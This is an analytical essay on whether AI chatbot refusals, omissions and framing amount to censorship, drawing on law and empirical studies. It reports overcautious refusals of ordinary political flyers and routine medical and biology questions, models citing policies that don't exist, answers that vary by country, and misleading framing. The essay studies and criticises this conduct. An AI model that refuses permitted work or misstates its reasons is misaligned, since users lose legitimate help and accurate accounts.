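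The people at the protest might have learned something from the flyer, although the person who wanted it was not mainly seeking information. The refusal could harm the protesters too, but only if she then gives up on the flyer.

### The authors and the model

A flyer about the Thai king would draw on criticisms that activists and journalists have already published. A chatbot's refusal to write it doesn't remove their work, and authors aren't generally entitled to have other people repeat them. A flyer that blended traces of thousands of texts also wouldn't carry any one author's message. The Council of Europe worries that generative AI separates works from their authors even when it does answer.

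Authors have a stronger case when the user wants a particular work. Suppose she pastes in an exiled activist's essay and asks for a translation, or asks a chatbot with web search to find it. If the chatbot refuses because of what the essay says about the king, the refusal comes between an identifiable speaker and a willing reader, much as in *Lamont*. Chatbots increasingly come between writers and readers. In the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, adopted in October 2025, free-expression officials from the UN and regional bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa warn that AI companies are becoming gatekeepers between the media and their audiences.

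Few people think the model is the one being censored. Sunstein, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Have the Right to Freedom of Speech?*, compares AI to a vacuum cleaner or a bar of soap, neither of which can have rights, and the Joint Declaration affirms that AI cannot claim human rights. But Salib (2024), who argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, notes that the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think nothing in existing law rules out rights for sufficiently complex AI systems.

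But even if a model could be a speaker, the refusal would be its speech. To call the model silenced, we would need reason to think it would rather have written the flyer, and post-training shaped whatever preferences it has. Sunstein adds that a program's lack of rights doesn't let governments regulate it however they like. His later article explains that restrictions on AI can still affect human speakers and listeners.

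### The company as speaker

The output may also be the company's own speech. Companies choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward, and Volokh and colleagues compare this to a publisher setting up a newspaper to produce reliable reporting. They are cautious about the comparison because employees haven't written or seen most of what a model produces. Dan Burk, a legal scholar they cite, likens AI output to patterns in clouds, which people may find meaningful although nobody created them to mean anything. Volokh and colleagues reply that developers design models to produce text that people understand. They leave the company's rights unresolved because they think users' rights are enough to protect the output from the government.

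The main legal support for the company comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could moderate posts. The Texas law forbade them to "censor" users for their viewpoints. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression. It relied on earlier decisions that Florida could not make a newspaper print a political candidate's reply to its criticism, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade include a gay and lesbian group. The organisers could reject a message they disliked even though they accepted nearly everyone else. The majority added that a state cannot override such choices merely because it wants a better balance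 of views.

If the flyers a model writes are the company's speech, its refusal to criticise one king after criticising many other leaders looks like the organisers' decision to turn away one group. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies *Moody* to chatbots in this way, arguing that American regulators use the word "steering" for what the Supreme Court calls editing.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reproduces passages in which several justices were less sure about AI. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, thought the First Amendment would protect a platform whose staff decided to remove posts promoting a candidate and then wrote an algorithm to find them. She was unsure about a platform that told an AI tool to decide which posts were "hateful" and remove them, because perhaps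 no person had chosen to reject any particular view. Justice Alito and two colleagues noted that the people who build such systems often don't understand the systems' decisions.

Barrett's distinction applies to the flyer. A company that decided its model should never criticise the Thai king has made a choice about what to say, whereas one that rewarded its model for avoiding danger, and ended up with a model that would not criticise him, resembles the platform that left the decision to a tool. McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) also reads *Moody* as protecting mainly the curation that enforces a platform's own published rules. Yet the Oversight Board found that models cited policies against criticising named leaders which, as far as it could tell, did not exist. A company can't easily defend such a refusal as its editorial judgement if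 it also says the refusal was unintended.

American courts have not decided whether chatbot output is speech, and one lawsuit that could have tested the question ended in a settlement, as AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* notes. Even a clear ruling for the companies would only establish what governments may do to them. CBS had the legal right to cut the short about Chinese censorship, and Messina still counts the cut as censorship. But CBS suppressed other people's work. If a chatbot's words belong wholly to the company, refusing to write the flyer silences nobody else. At most the company has censored itself, and if it did so because Thai officials threatened it, the Thai state is censoring the company.

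The arguments that Volokh and colleagues make for users and for companies support each other when a government wants to restrict a chatbot, but they conflict when the company itself refuses to answer. In that case, it matters whose speech the output mainly is.

### Speaker or channel

In a discussion published by FIRE, an American free-speech group, one participant said that freedom of the press means Benjamin Franklin is free to operate the press, not that the press itself is free. In this analogy, he cast the AI company as Franklin. But the user could equally say that she is Franklin, since she decides what to print, and that the company only built the press.

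There is a good case that a refusal suppresses the user's speech. If a company's model writes a flyer attacking King Charles for one person and a flyer praising him for the next, neither flyer expresses the company's opinion of him, and nobody at a protest would think it did. A tool that very many people use to say contradictory things seems closer to a postal service than to a newspaper. In *Lamont*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Holmes, who thought that the government could close the Post Office whenever it liked, but that while it ran the service, using the mail was almost as much a part of free speech as using our tongues. By the same reasoning, a company need not offer a chatbot, but while it does, it should not block messages because of their politics.

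The comparison's weak point is that a postal service does not write the letters. Alito distinguished services that curate from services such as Gmail that mostly carry messages. Crowell & Moring's *Why High Court Social Media Ruling Will Be Hotly Debated* reports that he called the latter "passive receptacles". A chatbot is not passive, because it writes the flyer, but it does so to the user's instructions. Some chatbots are plainly speakers. Techdirt describes Truthly, a chatbot that advertises a Catholic worldview, and few people would feel censored if it declined to write a flyer against the Pope. A general-purpose model that a bank, a school and a newspaper all build on has no such evident point of view.

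A chatbot can also be closer to a speaker for some requests than for others. The Council of Europe suggests judging AI-assisted expression partly by how much control a person had over it and how closely it reflects what they intended. A flyer that a user wrote is still her speech after a chatbot shortens it, but a chatbot's opinion of the king doesn't become her speech because she asked for it. The Board's flyer falls in between, because the user chose its target and purpose but none of its arguments.

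A flyer that a chatbot writes for a user is much like a ghostwritten speech, which belongs to the client even though the ghostwriter may refuse the job. We let the ghostwriter refuse because the work would take his time and make him argue for a cause he may dislike. These reasons apply only weakly to a company whose computers could produce the flyer in seconds without any employee reading it. The company can still have reasons to refuse, such as a fear that the flyer will get someone arrested, but it has to defend them on their merits and can't rely on the freedom of conscience that protects a person.

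### Whether users can go elsewhere

The usual reply is that a user refused by one model can switch to another. Cohen and Cohen made the same argument about people banned by a social media company. The case of the flyer offers some support for it. The Oversight Board tested ten models and found that on average they refused 34% of requests for flyers and satirical poems criticising authorities in restrictive countries, compared with 14% for permissive ones. Most requests about restrictive countries therefore succeeded, and a person refused by one model had a good chance of getting a flyer from another.

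The argument that users can switch chatbots is less convincing when they don't know they need to. A person can see a refusal and try elsewhere, but can't see that an answer has left something out. Users may also have less choice than the number of chatbots on sale suggests. Many products share one underlying model, so a user who tries three apps may be asking the same model each time. The Board points out that the businesses building these products may struggle to override the model's restrictions. Even separately built models may avoid the same subjects if their developers trained them on similar text or rewarded them for similar caution.

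An employer or school may allow only one chatbot, which leaves some people with no practical choice. The Council of Europe adds that a few large companies benefit from a cycle in which user data improves their products and better products attract more users, making it hard for new competitors to enter. The Joint Declaration calls on governments to address concentration. Neither names a market share at which refusing a request would become censorship.

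American law suggests judging a company by whether it can keep people from other sources, rather than by its market share. In the case about the candidate's reply, lawyers argued that newspapers had become local monopolies, but the Supreme Court still ruled for the newspaper. In 1997, however, it upheld rules that made cable companies carry local stations. The Court had explained in 1994 that even a monopoly newspaper cannot stop its readers from obtaining other publications, whereas a cable company controls most of what reaches its subscribers' televisions. By this test, a popular chatbot that refuses to write a flyer is like the newspaper, because the user can open another website. It would be more like the cable company if it were the only assistant on her phone or her only way to search for news, and if its refusals also kept her from other people's work.

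How much a refusal hinders the user also depends on what she can do without the chatbot. The person in Brisbane who writes English well and has several chatbots to choose from loses a few minutes. Cohen and Cohen, who think that censorship can be partial, may still count this as obstruction, but it is slight. Someone who writes little English, and whose employer provides a single chatbot, may end up without a flyer. If every major model refused, perhaps because their developers all feared the same government, even the person in Brisbane would have to write the flyer herself or do without one. Each company could have defended its refusal by pointing to its competitors until the last of them refused too, so the strength of that defense depends on which alternatives a particular user still has when she makes her request.

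## Refusing to discuss a political or scientific view

When a chatbot refuses a request, nobody has to debate what a complete answer would have contained, because the user gets no answer at all. People who accuse chatbots of censorship therefore tend to start with refusals. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the Oversight Board's results censorship, although he accepts that nobody knows what caused them. Someone who agrees with him could set out the argument like this:

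1. A person asks a chatbot to help her say or find out something that is legal where she lives.
2. The chatbot is able to help, since it carries out the same request about another country, person or theory.
3. It refuses, so she doesn't get what she asked for.
4. It refuses because of the political or scientific content of her request.
5. Withholding speech or information from people because of its political or scientific content is censorship.

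The flyers about the two kings are good evidence for much of this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer criticising King Charles, so it was clearly able to criticise a king, but it didn't write one about King Vajiralongkorn for the user in Australia.

It is harder to show that the model refused because of the political content. Replacing one king with another also changes how likely the flyer is to get someone arrested and how much the model has learned about the king. The conclusion leaves out conditions that most definitions of censorship include. Cohen and Cohen require an intention to suppress, and Messina requires a censor who sees the content as a threat. Suzor, who worked on the Board's study, thinks in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of its results. A company can also offer the ghostwriter's defence that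 declining to help someone speak doesn't stop her from speaking. A person can accept that a refusal is the clearest case of withholding something and still deny that it is censorship.

### Refusing a subject, an opinion or one side

Some chatbots refuse to discuss a whole subject, whatever view the user takes. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) describes a possible case. Its researchers sent models 37,500 queries. Of the 95 that ended in errors, about 70% concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. All the errors on that subject came from two models built by the French company Mistral. The researchers had first blamed their own software, so they rebuilt it and retried failed queries up to five times. They regard the pattern as a sign of potential censorship, although the cause can't be determined from the errors alone. *Just Asking Questions* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle conspiracy theories,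 found that they tended to rebut the theories with facts but often avoided political topics altogether. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, responded to 36 questions with one of three nearly identical stock replies.

Refusing to discuss a subject treats every view of it the same way, but may hurt some views more than others. If a chatbot in Varenia refused to discuss last year's election, President Oru's supporters would lose little, since he won, but people who wanted to know why his rivals were in jail would lose a great deal. A government with something to hide has good reason to prefer silence to debate. A ban on the subject could therefore be censorship if someone imposed it to protect Oru, or ordinary caution if the company stopped its chatbot from discussing elections in any country.

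Other chatbots discuss the subject but won't give an opinion. *MillStone* (2025) lists nineteen debated issues on which Claude Opus 4 took neither side in more than 30% of its baseline answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a test in which seven chatbots took political quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. Google's Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. These refusals are hard to call censorship, because they don't clearly suppress anyone's speech. Users miss only the chatbot's own opinion and can still find out what each side thinks, often from the same chatbot.

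A chatbot may also argue one side of a question and refuse to argue the other. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) tested this by requesting Facebook posts for and against controversial statements, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They were generally willing to support one side but not the other, though the evidence for this was anecdotal. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who wrote the report, acknowledge that rules other than those on hate speech may have caused some of the refusals.

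Refusing to argue one side of an issue is closest to what people ordinarily mean by censorship. The chatbot will write advocacy for the other side, so the refusal seems to depend on the view itself rather than the subject. Such refusals aren't always wrong, because opposing views aren't always equally harmful. For example, there is good reason for a chatbot to condemn a massacre but refuse to celebrate one.

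Outright refusals of political requests seem to have become less common since those early tests. When Gizmodo's *We Tested AI Censorship* put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots in 2024, many refused to provide information that a Google search would find. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that some models had become more open by April 2025. The Future of Free Speech now describes outright refusal as rare and reports modest evidence that models argue against requests instead. It also suggests that models are more cautious about requests that are easier to act on and might reach many people. A protest flyer is easy to act on and might reach many people, which may be why the Oversight Board still found many refusals in 2026.

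### The Oversight Board's experiment

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies: two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and one each from Meta and xAI. Newer models have since replaced them. The Board compared five "restrictive" countries, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, with five "permissive" ones, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The restrictive countries were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive ones were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country the Board named four targets: a high office, a particular person, a governing institution such as the House of Lords, and the government in general.

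The Board wrote seven requests. Two were for criticism of the target, in a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

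The Board sent every request five times, in English, from Australia, with the cloud services' optional filters off. It received 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses and lost the rest to technical failures. Human reviewers labelled a sample of responses as refusals or not, and the Board used their labels to build programs that classified the others. On a separate sample of 390 responses, the programs agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

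| Request | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant. After allowing for variation between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Calvert reports a refusal rate of 45% for China alone. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks. Some refusals mentioned the protest, including one from DeepSeek-R1 that warned a flyer could incite discord in China.

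The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, wrote every flyer and limerick. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about permissive countries and 30% of those about restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively. The next table shows how many flyers two of the models wrote about named leaders, out of five requests for each leader.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
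|---|---|---|
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 5 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 0 |

Restrictive laws explain only part of this pattern. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer criticizing Erdoğan and all but one criticizing the Saudi crown prince, although Turkey and Saudi Arabia both punish such criticism.

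Taiwan is a bigger problem for the idea that models reproduce restrictive laws. It has robust protections for free speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, above at least one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. (The Board's Taiwan figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models conflict with the rest of its report, apparently because some rows of a table are in the wrong order.)

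Some models may treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive, which would be closer to avoiding a subject than to following a law. Chinese censorship is a less plausible explanation, even though China claims Taiwan, because the Chinese government would probably welcome a flyer attacking President Lai, and a model that reflected its preferences should write one readily. The Board could have tested whether models were avoiding the subject by also asking for flyers that praised each leader, since such models would refuse those too.

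The models' stated reasons often didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan on the grounds that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all ten flyers about Trump and Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law to a user in Australia. DeepSeek-V3 refused to write a flyer about the Saudi government partly because of norms against "interference in sovereign states". Many of Llama 4 Maverick's refusals gave no reason.

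Models don't reliably describe their own workings, so these statements are weak evidence of why the models refused. But the statements also give a user no reason to suspect that her choice of politician mattered. The companies could have explained the refusals, but when the Associated Press emailed several of them about the study, none replied immediately (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*).

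When models did give opinions, their answers also varied with the country. They were more likely to tell the user to support a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. These results may be compatible, because a person can think a government deserves protest and still advise a friend to stay at home. Many of the models were probably warning the user about arrest or injury. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries.

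That explanation doesn't fit every answer. Whenever either DeepSeek model answered a question about protesting against a Chinese authority, the answer was that there was no good reason to. DeepSeek-V3 also gave favourable answers to all 60 opinion requests about China. Models that refuse most opinion requests contributed few answers to these comparisons, so the results mainly describe DeepSeek's models, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

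### Whether a two-sided answer is a refusal

The 41% refusal rate for opinions includes two-sided answers that didn't say yes or no. When asked whether the user should support the Japanese government, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it depended on the user's values and view of particular policies. Grok 4 Fast replied "No," the only one of the two answers that counted as compliance under the Board's rules.

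The Board applied the same standard to every country, so the comparison between countries is fair. But it counted both outright refusals to answer and two-sided answers as refusals, so the figure doesn't mean that models kept quiet about 41% of the questions. The Board doesn't report how many there were of each kind. A user who reads the best arguments for and against the Japanese government learns more about it than one who reads "No." If censorship means keeping ideas from people, an answer that presents both sides is nearly the opposite, since it withholds only a verdict that the user can reach herself.

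Two-sided answers can still be evasive. If someone asks whether Oru jailed his rivals, replying that some people think so and others disagree would conceal a fact. A chatbot that judged some governments freely but became neutral whenever the subject was China would also be suspicious. The Board's overall figures don't show this pattern, since models refused to give opinions equally often for permissive and restrictive countries. But Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often for permissive countries, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often for restrictive ones.

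A similar question applies to the figures for violent content. When a chatbot was asked to argue that violence can be justified and replied that it cannot, the Board counted the reply as a refusal. The chatbot had not done the task, but it had given a clear answer on the subject. This objection applies less to the flyer results, since a neutral or flattering flyer would be useless to someone on her way to a protest.

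### Telling safety from politics

Few people would object when a chatbot refuses to encourage an assassination, and the models refused nearly all such requests, whether the target was in a restrictive or permissive country. Refusing a request for a critical flyer is harder to classify because a model might do so to protect the user or to avoid the criticism.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate these motives with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They based half on posts that the social network X had removed or withheld, either under its own rules or at a government's request. The rest came from a list of questions likely to trigger censorship in China, which they adapted to other countries. They extracted the topics of each prompt and put them into a bland question that began "Can you answer questions about". The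 bland question asks for nothing harmful, even if the original prompt did, so they counted any refusal to answer it as censorship.

The seven models in the study refused between 20% and 63% of the original prompts. Six of them refused between 1% and 12% of the bland questions. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, had a reported refusal rate of 27%, but this figure excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up about 3% of all its replies.

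The test doesn't separate safety from politics. A model that answers "no" to the bland question may lack information about the topic, and one that answers "yes" may still refuse the questions that follow. The bland version also removes both the harmful and the political parts of a prompt. If a model refuses to write a post inciting hatred of a minority but agrees to answer questions about that minority, we still can't tell whether safety or politics caused the refusal.

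Yadav and colleagues also interpret the results in two opposite ways. They write in the introduction that a drop in refusals after the political content is removed suggests political censorship, but their method counts only the remaining refusals as censorship, so a large drop is a good sign. Refusals by Llama 3.3 70B fell from 32.5% to under 1%, the largest proportional drop of the seven models, which makes it the worst by the first standard and the best by the second.

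They came closer with a second test, in which they altered two models' internal representations of the prompts to remove the concept of politics while trying to leave everything else intact. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 63% to 15%. This would be good evidence that politics was causing most of its refusals if the procedure had removed only that concept. But it also made LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, stop working entirely, so it may have removed much more.

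A better test would keep the task the same and change one thing at a time. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) does this for biology. Each of its 47 sets contains three prompts for the same protein-design work on different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled microbe. If a model refuses only the third, the target's risk is the likely reason. A political version might use two requests for a flyer about the Thai king, one for a protest in Brisbane and one for a protest in Bangkok. If a model refused both, concern for the protester's safety would be a poor explanation.

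Even a perfect experiment could not separate the two completely. The Bangkok flyer is dangerous only because the Thai state punishes people for criticising the king. A chatbot that refuses to write it may protect the user from arrest, but it does so by helping the state suppress criticism.

### Leaving out a view and refusing to discuss it

Chatbots can leave out some scientific views because the evidence is against those views, a reason that rarely applies in politics. An answer about how vaccines work doesn't need to include every theory about their supposed dangers. Clark and colleagues exclude rejections for poor quality from their definition of scientific censorship, and the same exemption should apply to chatbots. But that doesn't justify refusing to discuss a claim when a user asks about it. The user may want to know what the claim is, why people believe it or what is wrong with it.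 If the evidence is weak, the chatbot has reason to answer critically, which it can't do if it refuses to discuss the claim.

Chatbots generally handle refuted claims well. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of several statements from 0 to 100. One was a strong version of Lamarckism, the theory that parents pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Every model gave it an average score between 0 and 5, and none refused to rate it. These low ratings did not suppress Lamarckism, whereas a chatbot that wouldn't explain the theory to a student of the history of biology would be withholding information.

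The origin of COVID-19 is a harder case because it remains unsettled. The virus may have reached people from an infected animal or through a laboratory accident. A chatbot can reasonably report that one explanation has more support if it describes the evidence, but it can't justify omitting the other by claiming that researchers have refuted it. If a company made its chatbot avoid the laboratory hypothesis for fear of offending China or encouraging prejudice against Chinese people, that would be censorship as Clark and colleagues define it.

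However, a user who met such a refusal could easily conclude that the company was protecting China when a filter had only reacted to her vocabulary. Questions about a laboratory accident are likely to contain technical words about viruses, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives "pathogen" and "immune evasion" as examples of phrases likely to set off safeguards against biological weapons. Asking the same technical question about another virus could help her tell which explanation is right.

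Some hypotheses offend people even though researchers have studied them thoroughly. A student might ask a chatbot whether men and women differ on average in spatial ability, which psychologists have investigated for decades. A careless answer could encourage prejudice. But if a company made its chatbot refuse because the answer might upset people, this would also be censorship under Clark and colleagues' definition. The refusal might still be justified, but the company would have to argue that it prevented more harm than it caused.

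The reasons for refusing are mixed when a claim is both offensive and poorly supported. The main statement that Scarso and colleagues tested was both, and followed the work of Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist writer who starts from accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and concludes that migration harms the genetic interests of ethnic groups. Most models gave the statement low scores, but in November 2025 two versions of xAI's Grok rated it 70 and 75. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate it in all 15 attempts through Anthropic's website, but scored it 25 every time through the programming interface. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 attempts. Later versions of both models rated it without refusing.

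Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any score puts the statement on the same scale as established science. They have a point, especially since the models gave reasons for refusing. Claude wrote that a number would lend credibility to contested and ideologically loaded claims, which is more informative than a score of 25. Both models discussed the view but declined to score it, so their refusals resemble withholding an opinion.

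But neither model refused to score Lamarckism, which also lacks support, so poor evidence can't have been the whole reason. The statement may have been harder to score because it mixed accepted ideas with unsupported ones. But GPT-5.1 Chat also objected that the claims were socially harmful, which is unrelated to their quality.

### False balance

A company that wants to avoid accusations of censorship may give a discredited view too much weight. This is called false balance, which means presenting a question that evidence has settled as a debate between comparable positions. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, lists harmful behaviours that the model's developers want to prevent, including failing to correct the suggestion that climate scientists disagree about the basic facts.

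A chatbot that answers political questions with "it depends on what you value" can create false balance if it answers scientific questions the same way. The answer is reasonable for a question about Oru's record, because two people can agree on everything he has done and still disagree about whether he is a good president, but whether humans evolved doesn't depend on anyone's values. A chatbot has to distinguish between the two kinds of question, and some topics involve both. How much the climate will warm is a scientific question, but how much people should pay to prevent it depends partly on values.

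Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether users can push models into false balance by expressing doubt. Three small open models answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from simulated users who were neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers contained language that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented both sides as equal. None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much assertive language with strong sceptics as with neutral users.

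The result didn't hold equally well in every case. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. In climate conversations where the user kept expressing doubt over five turns, its corrections of myths became firmer but its statements of established fact became less firm. Counting assertive phrases is a rough measure of what a reader would take from an answer, and these models are much smaller than those behind the most popular chatbots. Still, the differences between subjects mean that a model that performs well on climate change may not perform well on vaccines.

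False balance misleads people without keeping any view from them, so it isn't censorship on most definitions. But careless accusations of censorship can encourage false balance. If critics object whenever a chatbot rejects a theory, the company's easiest response is to stop the chatbot from rejecting theories. Critics could more reasonably ask the company to make the chatbot describe a rejected theory accurately when a user wants to know about it, and explain why researchers reject it. This would also meet Mill's concern that people should hear mistaken opinions.

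### Refusals in biology and medicine

Some of the highest refusal rates that researchers measured in 2026 were for ordinary, uncontroversial questions about biology and medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 20% of questions about research abstracts, and 99% of questions that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for possible rare diseases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none of the same questions.

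Difficulty doesn't explain these refusals. Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing questions, mostly by refusing, and the other three models all answered 83% of those correctly. Removing the instruction to act as a clinical decision support system made little difference. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the rare-disease requests without it, the model still refused 91% of those it had refused before. Many refusals contained no text, which suggests that a filter had blocked the question before the model could answer. In other cases, the model had already produced substantial clinical reasoning when the block took effect.

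Wintermute and colleagues found that filters also block routine research tasks. They gave 61 such tasks, all adapted from published studies, to 16 combinations of models and the software that lets them work as agents. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from filters rather than from the models. Filters blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. The researchers think the filters were reacting to alarming words rather than to the underlying biology, though they add that the tasks were not perfectly safe and that an ideal system might refuse some of them.

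In their protein-design experiment, Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models identical prompts, and refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The rates depended on which company provided the model but did not differ significantly between American and Asian companies. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a general rule rather than a judgement about each request.

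It would be odd to describe these refusals as suppressing a view. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safeguards are meant to restrict work related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Withholding instructions for a biological weapon because they are dangerous would be justified censorship, like cutting the bomb-making scene in Messina's example. But the questions Fable 5 refused included cases of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that affects how the body processes food. Anthropic presumably doesn't consider information about its symptoms dangerous, so the filter made a mistake, and Messina's definition of censorship doesn't cover mistakes. Researchers in this field use the word more loosely. *BioTIER* (2026), for instance, describes the challenge for developers as refusing dangerous information without "over-censoring"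 useful science.

A mistaken block can still seriously damage someone's work. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* argues that scientists depend on so few models that researchers in a blocked field have no adequate substitute, and that only large corporations get access to unfiltered versions. A toxin researcher at a small university could then fall behind a competitor at a drug company even though nobody objects to her conclusions. Her complaint would be about access and unequal treatment. To show that a company was suppressing a view, she would need evidence that its filters blocked work supporting one conclusion and allowed equally hazardous work supporting another. The biology benchmarks can't provide that evidence because they compare tasks by risk.

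## Leaving out, framing and emphasising

A chatbot can answer a political question and still leave out something important. Such omissions matter more as outright refusals become less common. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), none of the 13 models refused when users stated a political opinion without revealing their identity. If chatbots censor political information, they may do much of it in answers that look complete.

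### Four ways to change an answer

Omission means leaving out something a reader would reasonably expect, and framing is a broader idea. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. He thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, so omission is one way of framing. A writer can also frame a subject without omitting any facts, by choosing what comes first and what gets the most space.

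The political scientist James Druckman, in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), contrasted emphasis framing with equivalence framing, which states the same fact in different words. "95% of workers have jobs" and "5% of workers are unemployed" are equivalent, and a reader who sees one can work out the other. Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others, as when an article about a rally focuses on public safety rather than free speech. It can leave a reader less informed, because she can't work out the free speech argument from an article that covers only public safety.

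Suppose someone asks how Varenia's state-owned mine has affected people living nearby. A short but fair answer might be: "The mine employs 4,000 people. Last March it leaked arsenic into the river, and three villages lost their drinking water." A chatbot could change this answer in at least four ways without stating anything false.

| Change | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| Omission | "The mine employs 4,000 people." |
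| Emphasis framing | "The mine has brought 4,000 jobs to a valley that young people used to leave in search of work. It leaked arsenic last March, and three villages lost their drinking water." |
| Added warning | "The mine employs 4,000 people. Last March it leaked arsenic into the river, and three villages lost their drinking water. This is a sensitive subject, so please check any claims with official sources." |
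| Misleading implication | "The mine employs 4,000 people. Inspectors tested the river last January and found no arsenic." |

The answer about the inspectors hides the leak and also leads the reader to believe that the river is clean, although the inspectors came two months too early to find anything. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying, which requires saying something false, from misleading, which can convey a falsehood through true statements. She argues that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them. If she is right, a company can't excuse this answer by pointing out that every sentence is true. But the complaint would be about deception, and it would apply even if nobody had wanted to conceal the leak.

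The other changes are easier to defend. The jobs are real and relevant, and someone who reads the answer that emphasises them still learns about the arsenic. The main problem with the warning is that it refers readers to the government that owns the mine.

### Counting what other models mention

To show that an answer leaves something out, a researcher needs a standard for what it should have contained. Noels and colleagues based theirs on other models. In their April 2025 study, they asked 14 models released in 2024 to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in each of the UN's six official languages that the model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals, and the researchers set aside another 8.8% because they didn't match the person's Wikipedia page.

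They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each description alongside lists of human rights, UN development goals and international crimes, and record any praise of the person or accusations against them. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned a point, whether favourable or unfavourable, the researchers counted leaving it out as soft censorship. Their examples are leaving out Edward Snowden's influence on privacy rules and leaving out accusations of genocide against Joseph Stalin.

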